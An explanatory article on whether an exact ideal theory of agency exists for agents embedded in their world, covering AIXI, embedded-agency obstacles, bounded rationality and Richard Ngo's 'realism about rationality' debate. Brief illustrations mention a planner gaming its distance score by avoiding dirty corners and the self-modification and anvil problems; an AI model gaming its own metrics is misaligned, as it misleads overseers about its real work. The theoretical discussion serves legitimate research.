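# Realism about rationality: can there be an exact ideal theory for agents that are part of their world?

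## What an ideal theory of agency is, and what changes when the agent is part of the world

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. An ideal theory of agency is an exact account of how an agent would act if it reasoned as well as possible. A long-standing candidate in economics and philosophy is the rule that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this rule to an agent he called AIXI, which starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings and has to learn about them as it acts.

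AIXI's definition fits on one line and leaves very little vague. But it places the agent outside the world it acts on, as a player is outside a video game, whereas every real agent is part of its world. Researchers disagree about whether an equally exact ideal exists for agents inside their world, or whether "perfect rationality" no longer has a definite meaning for them. Realism about rationality is the view that intelligence stays well defined even in the limit of perfect rationality.

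### The loop between agent and environment

For example, a robot might vacuum a room while a desktop computer in the corner steers it by radio. The computer's location will matter a good deal later, but the standard theory does not take it into account.

In each cycle *k*, the agent takes an action *a<sub>k</sub>* (say, "turn left"), and the environment returns an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* (a camera image) and a numerical reward *r<sub>k</sub>* (the grams of dust just collected). The observation and reward together make up a percept. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history, including those that never occur.

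The environment is a rule too. It gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. A policy π and an environment ν together settle how probable every complete history is, and the value of the policy is the total reward over a lifetime of *m* cycles, averaged with those probabilities:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \sum_{\text{histories } h} P(h \mid \pi, \nu)\,\bigl(r_1 + \dots + r_m\bigr)$$

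If the robot's designer knew ν, the ideal policy would be the one with the highest value. But the designer does not know ν, and a robot built to work in any room cannot rely on such knowledge anyway.

### The universal prior and AIXI's formula

The Bayesian remedy is to spread probability over a hypothesis class, a set of environments the agent might be in, and to update that probability as percepts arrive. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, breaks the design of such an agent into three questions: what counts as a possible environment, how to score an agent in one of them, and how much weight to give each environment in the total score. For the first and third, AIXI uses the answers Ray Solomonoff gave in 1964 for pure prediction. The possible environments are all those that some computer program can generate. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets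 the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit.

This weighting, called the universal prior, is a version of Ockham's razor. A counting argument supports it. The number of programs doubles with each added bit of length, so any single long program can have only a small share of the probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a predictor that starts from this prior and discards programs as the data contradict them converges to the true probabilities for any computable source of data.

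AIXI adds actions and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the agent's choice in cycle *k*. With *e<sub>i</sub>* for the percept of cycle *i* (*o<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>* together), and 1:*m* for all the cycles from 1 to *m*, the definition is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

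The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that would output exactly the listed percepts in response to the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*. Some of those percepts have already occurred, so programs that fail to reproduce them are excluded, which is the only way AIXI learns. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the percepts that the environment might send, and each max selects the best action given the percepts seen by then. The arg max at the far left picks the action for the present cycle.

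A toy case shows why the alternation matters. Suppose that only two programs still fit the robot's history. In the shorter one, the space under the sofa is always clean. In the other, which is two bits longer, 10 grams of dust gather there every cycle. The two extra bits cut its weight to a quarter of the shorter program's, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The open floor yields 3 grams a cycle under both programs. With one cycle left, cleaning under the sofa yields 0.2 × 10 = 2 grams on average, so the robot cleans the open floor. With two cycles left, it tries the sofa first. If there is dust, it stays there and collects 20 grams in all; if not, it returns to the floor and ends with 3. The average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4 grams, against 6 for cleaning the floor twice. The robot therefore explores without needing a separate reward for it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and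 colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that AIXI explores where exploration raises its expected reward and stops once it is certain enough.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, though it does not collect the most reward in every environment. Even this guarantee is weaker than it looks, because *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never come to act well with a badly chosen version of the prior. AIXI's formula defines an ideal that no computer can run exactly and that algorithms can only approximate.

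### What dualism takes for granted

AIXI's formula has no term for the computer that evaluates it, even when that computer is in the corner of the room. The symbol *q* ranges over programs that produce the room, the dust and the sofa, but none of these programs represents the computer as what chooses the actions.

An agent modelled in this way is a dualistic agent, and the model makes several assumptions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, stress that the policy is fixed: the actions respond to percepts, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the rule that produces the actions. The channels are also fixed. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a dualistic agent as one that influences the environment only through its actions, while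 the environment has no other information about the agent. AIXI's environment is a Turing machine that reads actions from one tape and writes percepts to another. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that each tape runs in one direction only. Finally, the agent is bigger than anything it models. It weighs every program and works out what each would do until the end of the agent's lifetime.

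Under dualism, an agent can still have a body. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its limbs. The battery and limbs are then part of the environment, and AIXI can learn about them as it learns about any other object. Likewise, the vacuum robot's wheels and brushes pose no special problem, but the desktop computer does, because it computes the robot's choices. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he uses the word more loosely than is now common. In the stricter sense, an embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, so physical processes in that world run it and can alter it.

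Dualism does no harm for many purposes. Everitt and colleagues call it accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games. A vacuum robot whose computer is locked in a cupboard would also lose little by leaving that computer out of its model of the world. Everitt and colleagues say dualism fails when several agents run the same source code, so that one agent's decision is logically tied to another's, and when an agent has to check, repair or upgrade itself.

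### Three obstacles for an agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to illustrate the difference between an agent outside its world and one inside it. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. They write that AIXI is a good theory of Alexei but that nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy, and they name three obstacles to finding one.

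Alexei chooses by arg max, which means taking the function from button presses to scores and finding the input with the highest output. AIXI has such a function under each hypothesis, because it can feed the program *q* any sequence of actions and read off the result. Emmy has no function from actions to outcomes. The computer in the corner can't do with the room what AIXI does with *q*, because the room contains the computer, and the computer will do one particular thing. The facts of the room don't include what would have happened if it had done something else.

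One solution is to treat the action as an event like any other and ask for the probability of a percept given that action. But suppose the robot's computer examines its own program and becomes certain that the robot will turn right. Then P(left) = 0, and the probability of anything given a left turn is 0/0, which is undefined. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by requiring the agent's model to give each of its possible actions a nonzero probability. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this makes the conditional probability defined but not sensible. If the robot could turn left only through a memory fault, it will expect a left turn to come with all the other consequences of a memory fault, and will avoid turning left for that reason.

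Even with well-behaved probabilities there is a decision rule to choose. Dust clogs the computer's fan, let us say, and a computer with a clogged fan runs slowly and tends to settle for the short route round the room. Taking the short route is then evidence of a clogged fan, though it does not clog anything. Write *s* for hidden facts such as the state of the fan, *a* for the action and *e* for the percept. Evidential decision theory lets the action count as evidence about *s*, while causal decision theory does not:

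$$P_{\text{evid}}(e) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{caus}}(e) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

If a clogged fan means a breakdown later in the day, an evidential robot rates the short route lower and a causal robot does not. The question of whether to lower the rating does not arise for a dualistic agent whose model gives the outcome probabilities for each action from the start.

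Soares describes a game in which an agent can lose its reward by computing too much. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can easily take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box and take all ten, for a reward of 10, but cracking it requires a great deal of computation. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys everything and the reward is 0 whatever the agent does. The same problem arises in the robot's room if a thermostat cuts the power when the computer runs hot. Soares points out that no pairing of agent and environment in AIXI's framework describes such a case, because the environment there receives only the agent's action and is unaffected by the computation that produced it. Adding heat as another output would not quite help, since the agent would then choose its heat and its action separately, whereas in the room the heat depends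 on which calculation leads to the action.

The second obstacle is that an embedded agent is smaller than the world, so no complete model of the world fits inside it. Restricting AIXI to a manageable hypothesis class does not solve this, for a reason Soares gives. Suppose the robot's computer considers only programs that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. To go through them all, the computer must itself run for more than *t* steps per cycle. Any program that models the room containing the computer must then also run for more than *t* steps, so the computer excludes it and assigns probability zero to its own existence.

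The missing condition is the grain of truth, which requires the hypothesis class to include the true world with a probability above zero. Even without it, if a Bayesian predictor starts by giving some rival predictor a weight of 1/1000, its total logarithmic loss will never exceed the rival's by more than about 10 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 1000), however long the two run and whatever the world is like. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that without the grain of truth, the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and it may misjudge averages badly and get cause and effect wrong. The existing optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all need the grain of truth.

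A small agent might still hold the right hypothesis in compressed form. The robot could know the exact laws of the room and the position of every speck of dust, and lack only the time to work out where the dust will settle. It would then be unsure of facts that follow from what it already knows, which is called logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for this, because a Bayesian agent by definition knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

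The remaining obstacle is that the agent must reason about itself as something that can change. Each later max in AIXI's formula assumes that the same maximiser will make that choice. This assumption can fail for the computer in the corner, because dust can slow it, its owner can install another program, and the robot can knock it off its table. Critics of AIXI call the extreme case the anvil problem, in which an agent that cannot represent the loss of its own computer has no reason to protect it. Everitt and colleagues write that the environment may modify the agent's algorithm, and that the agent may not take the actions it planned.

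Changes that improve the robot are no easier to handle. If the robot can order a faster processor or rewrite its own route planner, it has to judge whether a more capable version of itself will still aim to remove dust. The robot's parts may also work against each other. If the robot scores its route planner by distance covered, the planner might learn to avoid the dirtiest corners, where progress is slow.

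These difficulties overlap. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which physical events count as the agent's output. Demski and Garrabrant would accept an ideal that no machine could ever run if it explained how Emmy reasons, so their objection to AIXI is not that it needs too much computation. They make the contested claim that Emmy must solve problems of a different kind from Alexei's, so even a perfect approximation to Alexei would leave hers unsolved.

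### Two meanings of "ideal theory"

People who argue about whether an ideal theory exists for agents like Emmy do not always want the same thing from it. Some want an optimality notion, a definition of what makes one policy or program at least as good as every rival. AIXI uses one that compares policies by their expected reward under the universal prior. Others would be content with a rationality criterion, an exact condition that each agent either meets or fails and that many different agents might meet.

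In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define optimality for machines with limited resources. They object that perfect rationality requires the best action at every instant, but choosing an action takes computation and therefore time, so no agent can meet this standard outside trivial environments. They therefore compare programs instead of actions. For the vacuum robot, the optimal program is the one that would collect the most dust in this kind of room, out of all the programs the robot's computer can run. If the set of programs is finite and each has a score, at least one program must score highest, even if nobody can find it.

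The rationality criterion in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) is quite different. It requires, roughly, that an agent facing a long series of decisions should not keep overestimating its rewards, and that it should keep testing any strategy that promises more than the agent expects until the strategy's record gives grounds for rejecting it. Both conditions are necessary. A robot that never leaves its charging dock and predicts that it will collect no dust meets the first condition, but it fails the second because it ignores the strategy "vacuum the floor and expect 2 grams", which would have collected the 2 grams. Computationally limited agents can meet both conditions, and two agents that do may still behave differently for a long time, because the conditions constrain them only in the long run.

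Oesterheld and colleagues also state that a theory of how best to use a fixed amount of computation on any given problem "cannot exist". This is compatible with Russell and Subramanian's definition of the best program for one machine and one task environment, because Oesterheld and colleagues rule out only a method that works for every problem.

Much of the dispute over realism depends on this difference. A decision problem that penalises the agent whatever it does is serious evidence against an ideal that must perform best in every environment, but it may not count against a criterion that requires only sensible learning. Sceptics can reply that an exact condition is hardly a theory of what the perfect agent would do if many conflicting ways of acting satisfy it. Hutter found a similar problem in his own framework, where the known notions of optimality tended to be either weaker than he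 wanted or too strong for any agent to achieve.

### Four questions to put to a theory

The term "ideal theory" covers such different things that it helps to ask the same questions about each candidate. Answering them for AIXI shows what the questions are meant to establish.

1. What exact condition does the theory state? For AIXI it is maximal expected reward under the universal prior. A theory that offers only a direction of travel, such as "reason better", has not yet given an answer.

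2. Can an agent inside a world of the kind the theory describes meet the condition? AIXI cannot. Its hypotheses are all computable and it is not, so none of the worlds it considers has room for it.

3. Does the theory fix behaviour, or does it leave a prior, an oracle (a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can) or a decision rule for someone to choose? Hutter calls AIXI "complete" because the formula determines its actions once the lifetime, the sets of actions and percepts and the universal machine *U* are in place. But *U* is a real choice, since it decides which programs count as short, and Genewein and colleagues grant that it may matter in practice.

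4. What line between agent and world does the theory still assume? AIXI has a wall with two slots in it. Other theories take down the wall and keep something of the line. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, hand their agent a finite list of options at every step, and for the computer in the corner somebody would first have to decide which of the things going on in the room count as its options.

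## The nine beliefs called realism about rationality

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in a short essay in September 2018. He modelled it on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The phrase describes a mindset he often met among people who study how to reason well and who worry about advanced AI. Ngo did not share this mindset, and he closely linked his disagreement to his doubts about agent foundations, the research field that looks for a mathematical account of agency. In his comparison, realists expect intelligence to be like momentum, which physicists define with an exact equation, while he expected it to be more like biological fitness, for which nobody can write such an equation.

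Ngo wanted to explain his position more than to justify it. He was optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world in general, but less so about using it to describe intelligent thought, because human minds, animal minds and artificial neural networks are all messy. He listed nine ideas that seem natural to a realist:

1. A simple but powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general.
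2. There is an ideal decision theory.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, will very probably be an "agent".
4. Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data) are foundations of the theory of knowledge.
5. The evidence for a claim fixes an objective degree of belief in it, even for a reasoner with limited computation.
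6. Aumann's agreement theorem, a result about when ideal reasoners can disagree, is relevant to humans.
7. Morality is quite like mathematics, so some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct.
8. An idealised process of reflection can define what humanity really wants, and its result depends little on morally arbitrary details.
9. Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even in someone skilled at avoiding the harm they might do.

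Ngo claimed that people who find some of these nine ideas natural tend to find the others natural too, not that all nine are false. When a commenter doubted that one concept could unite the list, Ngo granted that he might not be able to unify the intuitions behind it, but said he could still identify a cluster. Some readers recognised the cluster, and one wrote that the essay had named a way of thinking they fell into naturally. Another reader asked for a count of how many people saw realism as the crux of their own view, meaning that changing their mind about it would change their mind about the wider dispute, and how many only attributed it to others. Without such a count, the evidence that the nine ideas cluster comes from a few readers who chose to comment.

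Ngo also excluded "brute force approaches like AIXI" from what he meant by a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he did not count physics as a simple yet powerful description of biology. The laws of physics govern every cell in a kidney, but nobody can learn from them alone what a kidney does. Similarly, AIXI's formula covers the vacuum robot only because it covers everything computable, and an engineer who knows the formula still has to work out how a robot with a small computer could find the dust. AIXI is therefore no evidence for realism as Ngo described it in 2018, however exact its definition. AIXI consists of little more than Turing machines, a preference for short programs and expected reward, so a person could accept all of these ingredients and still not believe in a simple theory of intelligence as Ngo meant it.

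### Where the beliefs come apart

The ideas about a simple framework, an ideal decision theory and Turing machines all concern theory, but a person can accept one without accepting the others. Solomonoff's convergence theorem is a reason to think Turing machines are fundamental to prediction, but it does not settle whether the robot should treat its choice of route as evidence about its clogged fan. One commenter argued that many classes of decision problem have optimal solutions but that no decision theory can be optimal in all of them, since the world might penalize an agent for using that theory. The same commenter still thought it worth looking for simple theories of particular kinds of problem, such as those in which agents have copies. Another reader claimed to be a realist but denied that there is a true decision theory or a true morality. This reader believed only that some systems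 of reasoning are provably optimal within a given formal model.

A mathematician can accept all three ideas about theory, and think that something like AIXI is the right definition of perfect agency, but still deny that evidence fixes an objective degree of belief. She can deny this because, on a different universal machine, the program with dust under the sofa might be the shorter one by two bits, and the robot's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would swap. She can also be agnostic about ethics, because AIXI's formula does not specify what should be rewarded. And she can expect engineers to build AGI in a way her theory does not describe.

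Other people might believe in objective degrees of belief without believing in a simple theory that produces them. Consider whether a certain digit of π, far beyond any yet computed, is a 7. The answer follows from the definition of π, so a reasoner with unlimited computation would assign a probability of 0 or 1. For everyone else, one in ten seems right, and nine in ten seems hard to justify. Somebody convinced by such examples could believe that there is often one correct degree of belief for a limited reasoner, without having a view on whether morality is like mathematics or whether an ideal decision theory exists.

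Aumann's theorem needs stronger assumptions. Two people must start with the same prior probabilities and update perfectly on the information each receives, which may differ. If their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the numbers must be equal. For example, suppose two corners of a room are each dusty with probability 1/2, independently of each other. Anna has looked at the left corner and Ben at the right, and both saw dust. Anna says the probability that both corners are dusty is 1/2. Ben infers that she saw dust, since otherwise she would have said 0, and he answers 1. Anna then moves to 1 as well, so they agree without having told each other what they saw.

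But Ben could make this inference only because he knew where Anna had looked and trusted her to reason without error. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that people rarely know so exactly what information others might have, and that one mistake ruins the process. The commenter added that two people would do better to tell each other what they know. The replies also discussed a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a centre of agent-foundations research. At a party, a man offered to agree to disagree about whether AI could have an emotional life like ours, and Yudkowsky told him that Aumann's theorem ruled this out. A critic replied that if the theorem is about perfect Bayesian reasoners, it is true but does not apply to two people at a party. One can therefore accept both Aumann's theorem and an ideal theory of agency, and still think the theorem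 nearly useless for human arguments.

The idea that contradictions are very bad applies to both beliefs and preferences. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a cent for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three cents less. Ngo's version of the idea is stronger, because it counts contradictions as bad even in a person who foresees such traps and declines the trade. One commenter defended consistency by arguing that people who don't take care to work in one coherent direction may be going in circles without noticing. That is a good practical reason to look for contradictions, but it does not show that they are bad when they do no harm.

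The two ideas about ethics are also independent of each other. In the idea about reflection, Ngo was referring to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. Someone might believe in moral truths but doubt that human reflection would ever find them, or not believe in them but still expect reflection to converge because people have similar brains and needs. Someone with either view could also think that intelligence has no compact theory.

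In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo treated moral realism as a matter of degree. He defined moral progress as restating one's values in a better picture of the world, for example after starting to believe in a multiverse. The more realist someone is, the fewer possible outcomes they expect from this process, perhaps just one, while anti-realists expect many. An exact theory of agency need not favour either view. Another commenter on the 2018 essay counted at least five plausible metaethical positions that are compatible with realism about rationality. Some of these conflict with ideas on Ngo's list, so the commenter concluded that the list does not describe a single mindset.

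The prediction that AGI will be an agent depends partly on what people build and how they train it. Ngo put "agent" in quotation marks, and he seems to have meant a system that is well described as having beliefs and goals, not just one that acts. A realist about theory need not expect the first AGIs to fit that description. Soares, who formalized the problem of designing realistic world-models, has also written that the first minds humans make will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. He thinks what such a mind ends up doing depends on how it reflects on its internal tensions and resolves them. A sceptic about ideal theories could still expect AGI to have clear goals because its makers trained it to pursue them.

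The ideas can also be divided by the question they answer instead of by subject, as one commenter did. The first question was whether some possible AGI designs are better than others for reasons that are simple to state. The commenter put the simple framework, the ideal decision theory, the prediction about agents, the role of Turing machines and the likeness of morality to mathematics under this question. The second question was how practical it is today to talk about an actual person in these terms, for instance about the degree of belief that the person should have in some claim. On the first question, the commenter guessed that some designs are better than others but that many lie on the Pareto frontier, where no design can improve in one respect without getting worse in another. On this view there is no single best agent, but some agents are still objectively worse than others, so the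 view suits a rationality criterion better than an optimality notion.

### What might hold the cluster together

The essay grew out of a conversation about morality. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions and that it was fine to accept some contradictions among them. A friend objected that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food, where a person may want consistent tastes but ignore that wish when a taste is strong enough. The friend predicted that if somebody scaled Ngo up to be far more intelligent, with a brain many times larger, the contradictions would break his thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still consist of odd, loosely connected modules, and that there might be "no canonical way" to scale him up.

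This exchange suggests why people might hold so many of the nine ideas together. If every mind has one natural idealisation, it makes sense to ask what the idealised version would believe given the evidence, what it would value after reflection and which contradictions it would have removed. But if a mind can grow in several directions and none is more correct than the others, none of these questions has a single answer. Still, accepting one of the ideas doesn't logically commit someone to the rest. AIXI, for example, is exactly defined for any given source of rewards, but its definition includes no way to turn a person's conflicting wishes into such a source. So even if there were a perfect agent for every goal, there might be no fact about which of them is the perfected version of Ngo.

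Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and rationality*, argued for a tighter connection between the ideas about theory and those about ethics. Many people in the same community deny that there are objective facts about what anyone should do. Garfinkel thought this was hard to reconcile with their interest in normative decision theory and their apparent endorsement of Bayesian reasoning. He suggested that if there are no such facts, they resemble atheists who enthusiastically join theological debates. His argument has force against anyone who calls a decision theory ideal and means that people ought to follow it. It has less force against someone who only wants to know which policy collects the most reward under stated conditions, since a theorem on that question doesn't imply that anyone ought to follow the policy. An anti-realist about ethics can study agents in this way, as long as "ideal" only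 means collecting the most reward under those conditions.

Several people who work on agent foundations denied that realism was their crux. Abram Demski, one of the two researchers who contrasted Alexei and Emmy, wrote that even a strongly anti-realist view of rationality would hardly change his opinion of how important MIRI's kind of research is. He also called the position in Ngo's essay a straw man of the view it was aimed at. Another researcher did not believe in a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence "out there in the world", but worked on agent foundations because they still felt confused about the things those words describe. They thought that work on AI safety was close to hopeless until the confusion cleared. Realism did matter to a sceptic of MIRI's work, who wrote that believing in it would bring them closer to accepting MIRI's case for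 that work.

*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, has "something like" in its title because the participants disagree about what the dispute is. Ngo doubted that there was a theory to find, while Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mainly doubted that such a theory would help anyone build safe AI. One participant in the later debate thought it important to have an essay like Ngo's but judged Ngo's unfit for its purpose, since he, Shah and Demski had argued at length partly because they took "realism about rationality" to mean different things.

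### "Perfect fitness" and the limit of intelligence

Ngo accepted much of Demski's criticism, and by 2020 he considered his reply to it a better summary of his view than the essay itself. In the reply, he distinguished understanding how something functions from understanding its nature. People can understand how electricity functions, through the laws that relate voltage, current and resistance, before they know that it is a flow of electrons. Ngo had assumed that MIRI was trying to find out how intelligence functions, but Demski's comments persuaded him that MIRI was asking first about its nature. He then replaced his list of nine ideas with two hypotheses.

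One is the intelligibility of intelligence, a name that Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár had already used. It concerns how lawlike the best description of how intelligence works will be. The other, still called "realism about rationality", concerns how well defined intelligence is in the limit, which Ngo identified with perfect rationality. He chose the word "rationality" because people who use it usually assume that a perfect form exists. By contrast, a person can call one animal more intelligent than another without assuming that perfect intelligence exists.

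Either hypothesis can be true without the other. Perfect play in chess has an exact definition because the game is finite, so one could in principle work backwards from the final positions and label every position a win, a loss or a draw. There may still be no simple law that describes how strong players find good moves. Ngo saw fitness as the opposite case. Biologists have mathematics that connects fitness to the spread of genes, but he thought the extreme cases of fitness make no sense, so he was "not a realist about 'perfect fitness'" although he accepted the concept of fitness. He doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live for arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children, but he acknowledged that Thomas Malthus, who studied how populations grow in the long run, had done something similar.

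Perfect fitness is a strange idea because no organism is fittest in every habitat. A cactus is fitter than a water lily in a desert but less fit in a pond. AIXI's designer faced the same difficulty with environments and dealt with it by averaging over them. A biologist could likewise list every computable habitat, give the simpler ones more weight, and call an organism perfectly fit if it leaves the most descendants on average over a fixed period. Given a finite set of possible organisms, some organism would have the highest average. The definition would be exact, but biologists would have little use for it. Realism in Ngo's sense therefore requires both that a maximum can be written down and that it belongs to a good account of the property being maximized.

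A realist can answer that averaging over environments suits intelligence better than it suits fitness. A cactus cannot turn into a water lily when the rain comes, but a robot that learns can do well in many kinds of rooms, and the ability to learn an unfamiliar environment is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. This answer works if most reasonable weightings of the environments put roughly the same agents at the top, because the average then measures something real about them. If the ranking changes with every choice of universal machine, perfect intelligence has much the same problem as perfect fitness.

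Ngo also specified that "well defined" should be judged by the best understanding of intelligence that people will ever reach, not today's. That makes realism hard to refute. A paradox in a current theory may show only that the theory is poor, and only a general proof that no definition can succeed would count heavily against the hypothesis. The new wording also changes AIXI's place in the dispute. Ngo had excluded it in 2018 as a brute-force approach, but he now named it, along with decision theory and logical induction (a theory of reasoning with limited computation), as work on the limiting case.

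Demski disputed that description of logical induction, but he partly shared Ngo's doubts about the limit and agreed that agent foundations might emphasize it too much. On his account, the field inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and has been trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world. Ngo answered that making an incoherent starting point more modest would not make it useful. Demski replied that the starting point already works fairly well in practice, since a gambler can choose a quantity such as money, put probabilities on the outcomes and compare averages. That success supports using expected value as a tool, but it does not settle whether reasoners who keep improving approach any single ideal.

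### Ngo's change of mind

Ngo became less sceptical over the following years. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, he noted that the industrial revolution vastly increased people's ability to harness energy before anyone had a precise concept of energy. He hoped that people might likewise develop a precise concept of intelligence, one that still allowed for degrees. He had more trust in the intuition that faster and bigger brains get better at many things. Neither idea requires that there be a maximum, perfect intelligence.

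Ngo announced a much larger change in September or October 2025, in the comments on an essay about the methods of agent foundations. In that essay, *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) described the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. A critic of the field quoted some of Ngo's old remarks against it, including his complaint that realists instinctively compare intelligence with physics when sociology or the study of start-up companies might be a better model. Ngo replied that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his own essay to work out how close. He now thought that researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics.

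Ngo's views on theory and ethics had thus moved in the same direction, as one would expect if the cluster he described in 2018 is real. But the position he now endorses is broader than the old list. He approved of a passage by another commenter, Kaarel, about a rich field of study that includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic, Chomsky on syntax, Darwin on evolution and Pascal on probability, with much more still to come. Ngo would call this field "the study of intelligent agency" and give game theory a central place in it. In the same comment, Kaarel also warned against expecting a mysterious new final theory. Someone who accepts the passage Ngo praised could believe in many deep theories of thinking without believing that one simple framework unites them.

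When a reader asked for a write-up of the change, Ngo linked to the closest thing he had and to an argument that the usual distinction between "alignment" and "capabilities" research is really one between science and engineering. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo 2024) had called the usual distinction confused and proposed replacement definitions. It explains that people understand neural networks too poorly to say much about how they function, which is a reason to support research that aims at principled understanding. This is an argument for looking for a theory, but it does not show that perfect rationality is well defined.

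More recently, Ngo praised Resolution, an AI safety organisation, for taking seriously the idea that there are deep, principled theories of intelligence still to be discovered. He guesses that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI.

Ngo's current view of the limit is clearest in an exchange about AIXI. He has been developing the idea of a coalitional agent, which consists of many smaller agents that have different goals and cooperate. He wrote that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents converge "in the limit of optimality", but that until then coalitions are a much better model of realistic agents, including ones well beyond human ability. He thought AIXI would become relevant again only for agents that can plan in the real world as precisely as the chess program Stockfish plans in chess,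 which is far past the point where he would start using the word "superintelligence". He now seems willing to suppose that there is a limit, but he still does not expect it to explain much about the agents people are likely to meet.

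## Physics or biology as the model for a theory of intelligence

Ngo's contrast between momentum and fitness takes one concept from physics and one from biology. Momentum is mass times velocity for any object, whether a planet or a tennis ball. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave. Ngo did not expect biologists to find a simple equation that derives fitness from more basic traits. Fitness depends on the whole body, the genes and the environment together. Thick fur, for example, helps a fox in the snow but harms it in a desert, and the size of the effect depends on the fox's diet, its predators and how much heat its body produces.

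Ngo admitted that human intelligence lets people handle many problems that evolution never prepared them for, and that this favours the physics model. But he argued that an animal can also thrive in an environment unlike any its ancestors knew, and that this doesn't make its fitness any easier to write as a formula.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has since developed her own exact theory of agents, thought the comparison proved little. In her view, fitness has a good definition once people agree on what counts as a descendant. She noted that even momentum is not well defined in general relativity unless spacetime becomes flat at great distances, which ours does not. Physicists, biologists and economists nonetheless build successful mathematical models on concepts as fuzzy as "atom", "fitness" and "demand".

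### An exact law that takes fitness as given

Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher who hosts the AXRP podcast, mentioned the Price equation as a sign that the theory of evolution is quite formal, even if fitness itself is hard to specify. The equation relates the average of any trait in one generation to its average in the next. Write *z* for an individual's value of the trait, *w* for the number of its offspring and Δ*z* for the difference between the offspring's average value and the parent's. A bar marks an average over the population. Then

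$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The last term accounts for imperfect inheritance and is zero if offspring exactly resemble their parents.

Suppose a population has two equally common types. One has trait value 1 and leaves 2 offspring, the other has trait value 0 and leaves 1, and all offspring inherit their parent's trait value. The average number of offspring is 3/2 and the average trait value is 1/2. The average of *w* times *z* is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/2 = 1, so the covariance is 1 − 3/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Dividing by 3/2 gives 1/6, so the average trait value rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, since two of every three have trait value 1.

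The law holds for any trait in any population, but it doesn't supply the fitness values, here 2 and 1. If a hard winter reversed them, the average would fall to 1/3, and a biologist could not have foreseen that from the equation. Someone who counts the offspring afterwards is only using the equation to record a change that has already happened. To predict the next generation, a biologist has to estimate fitness from earlier generations or control the conditions in a laboratory.

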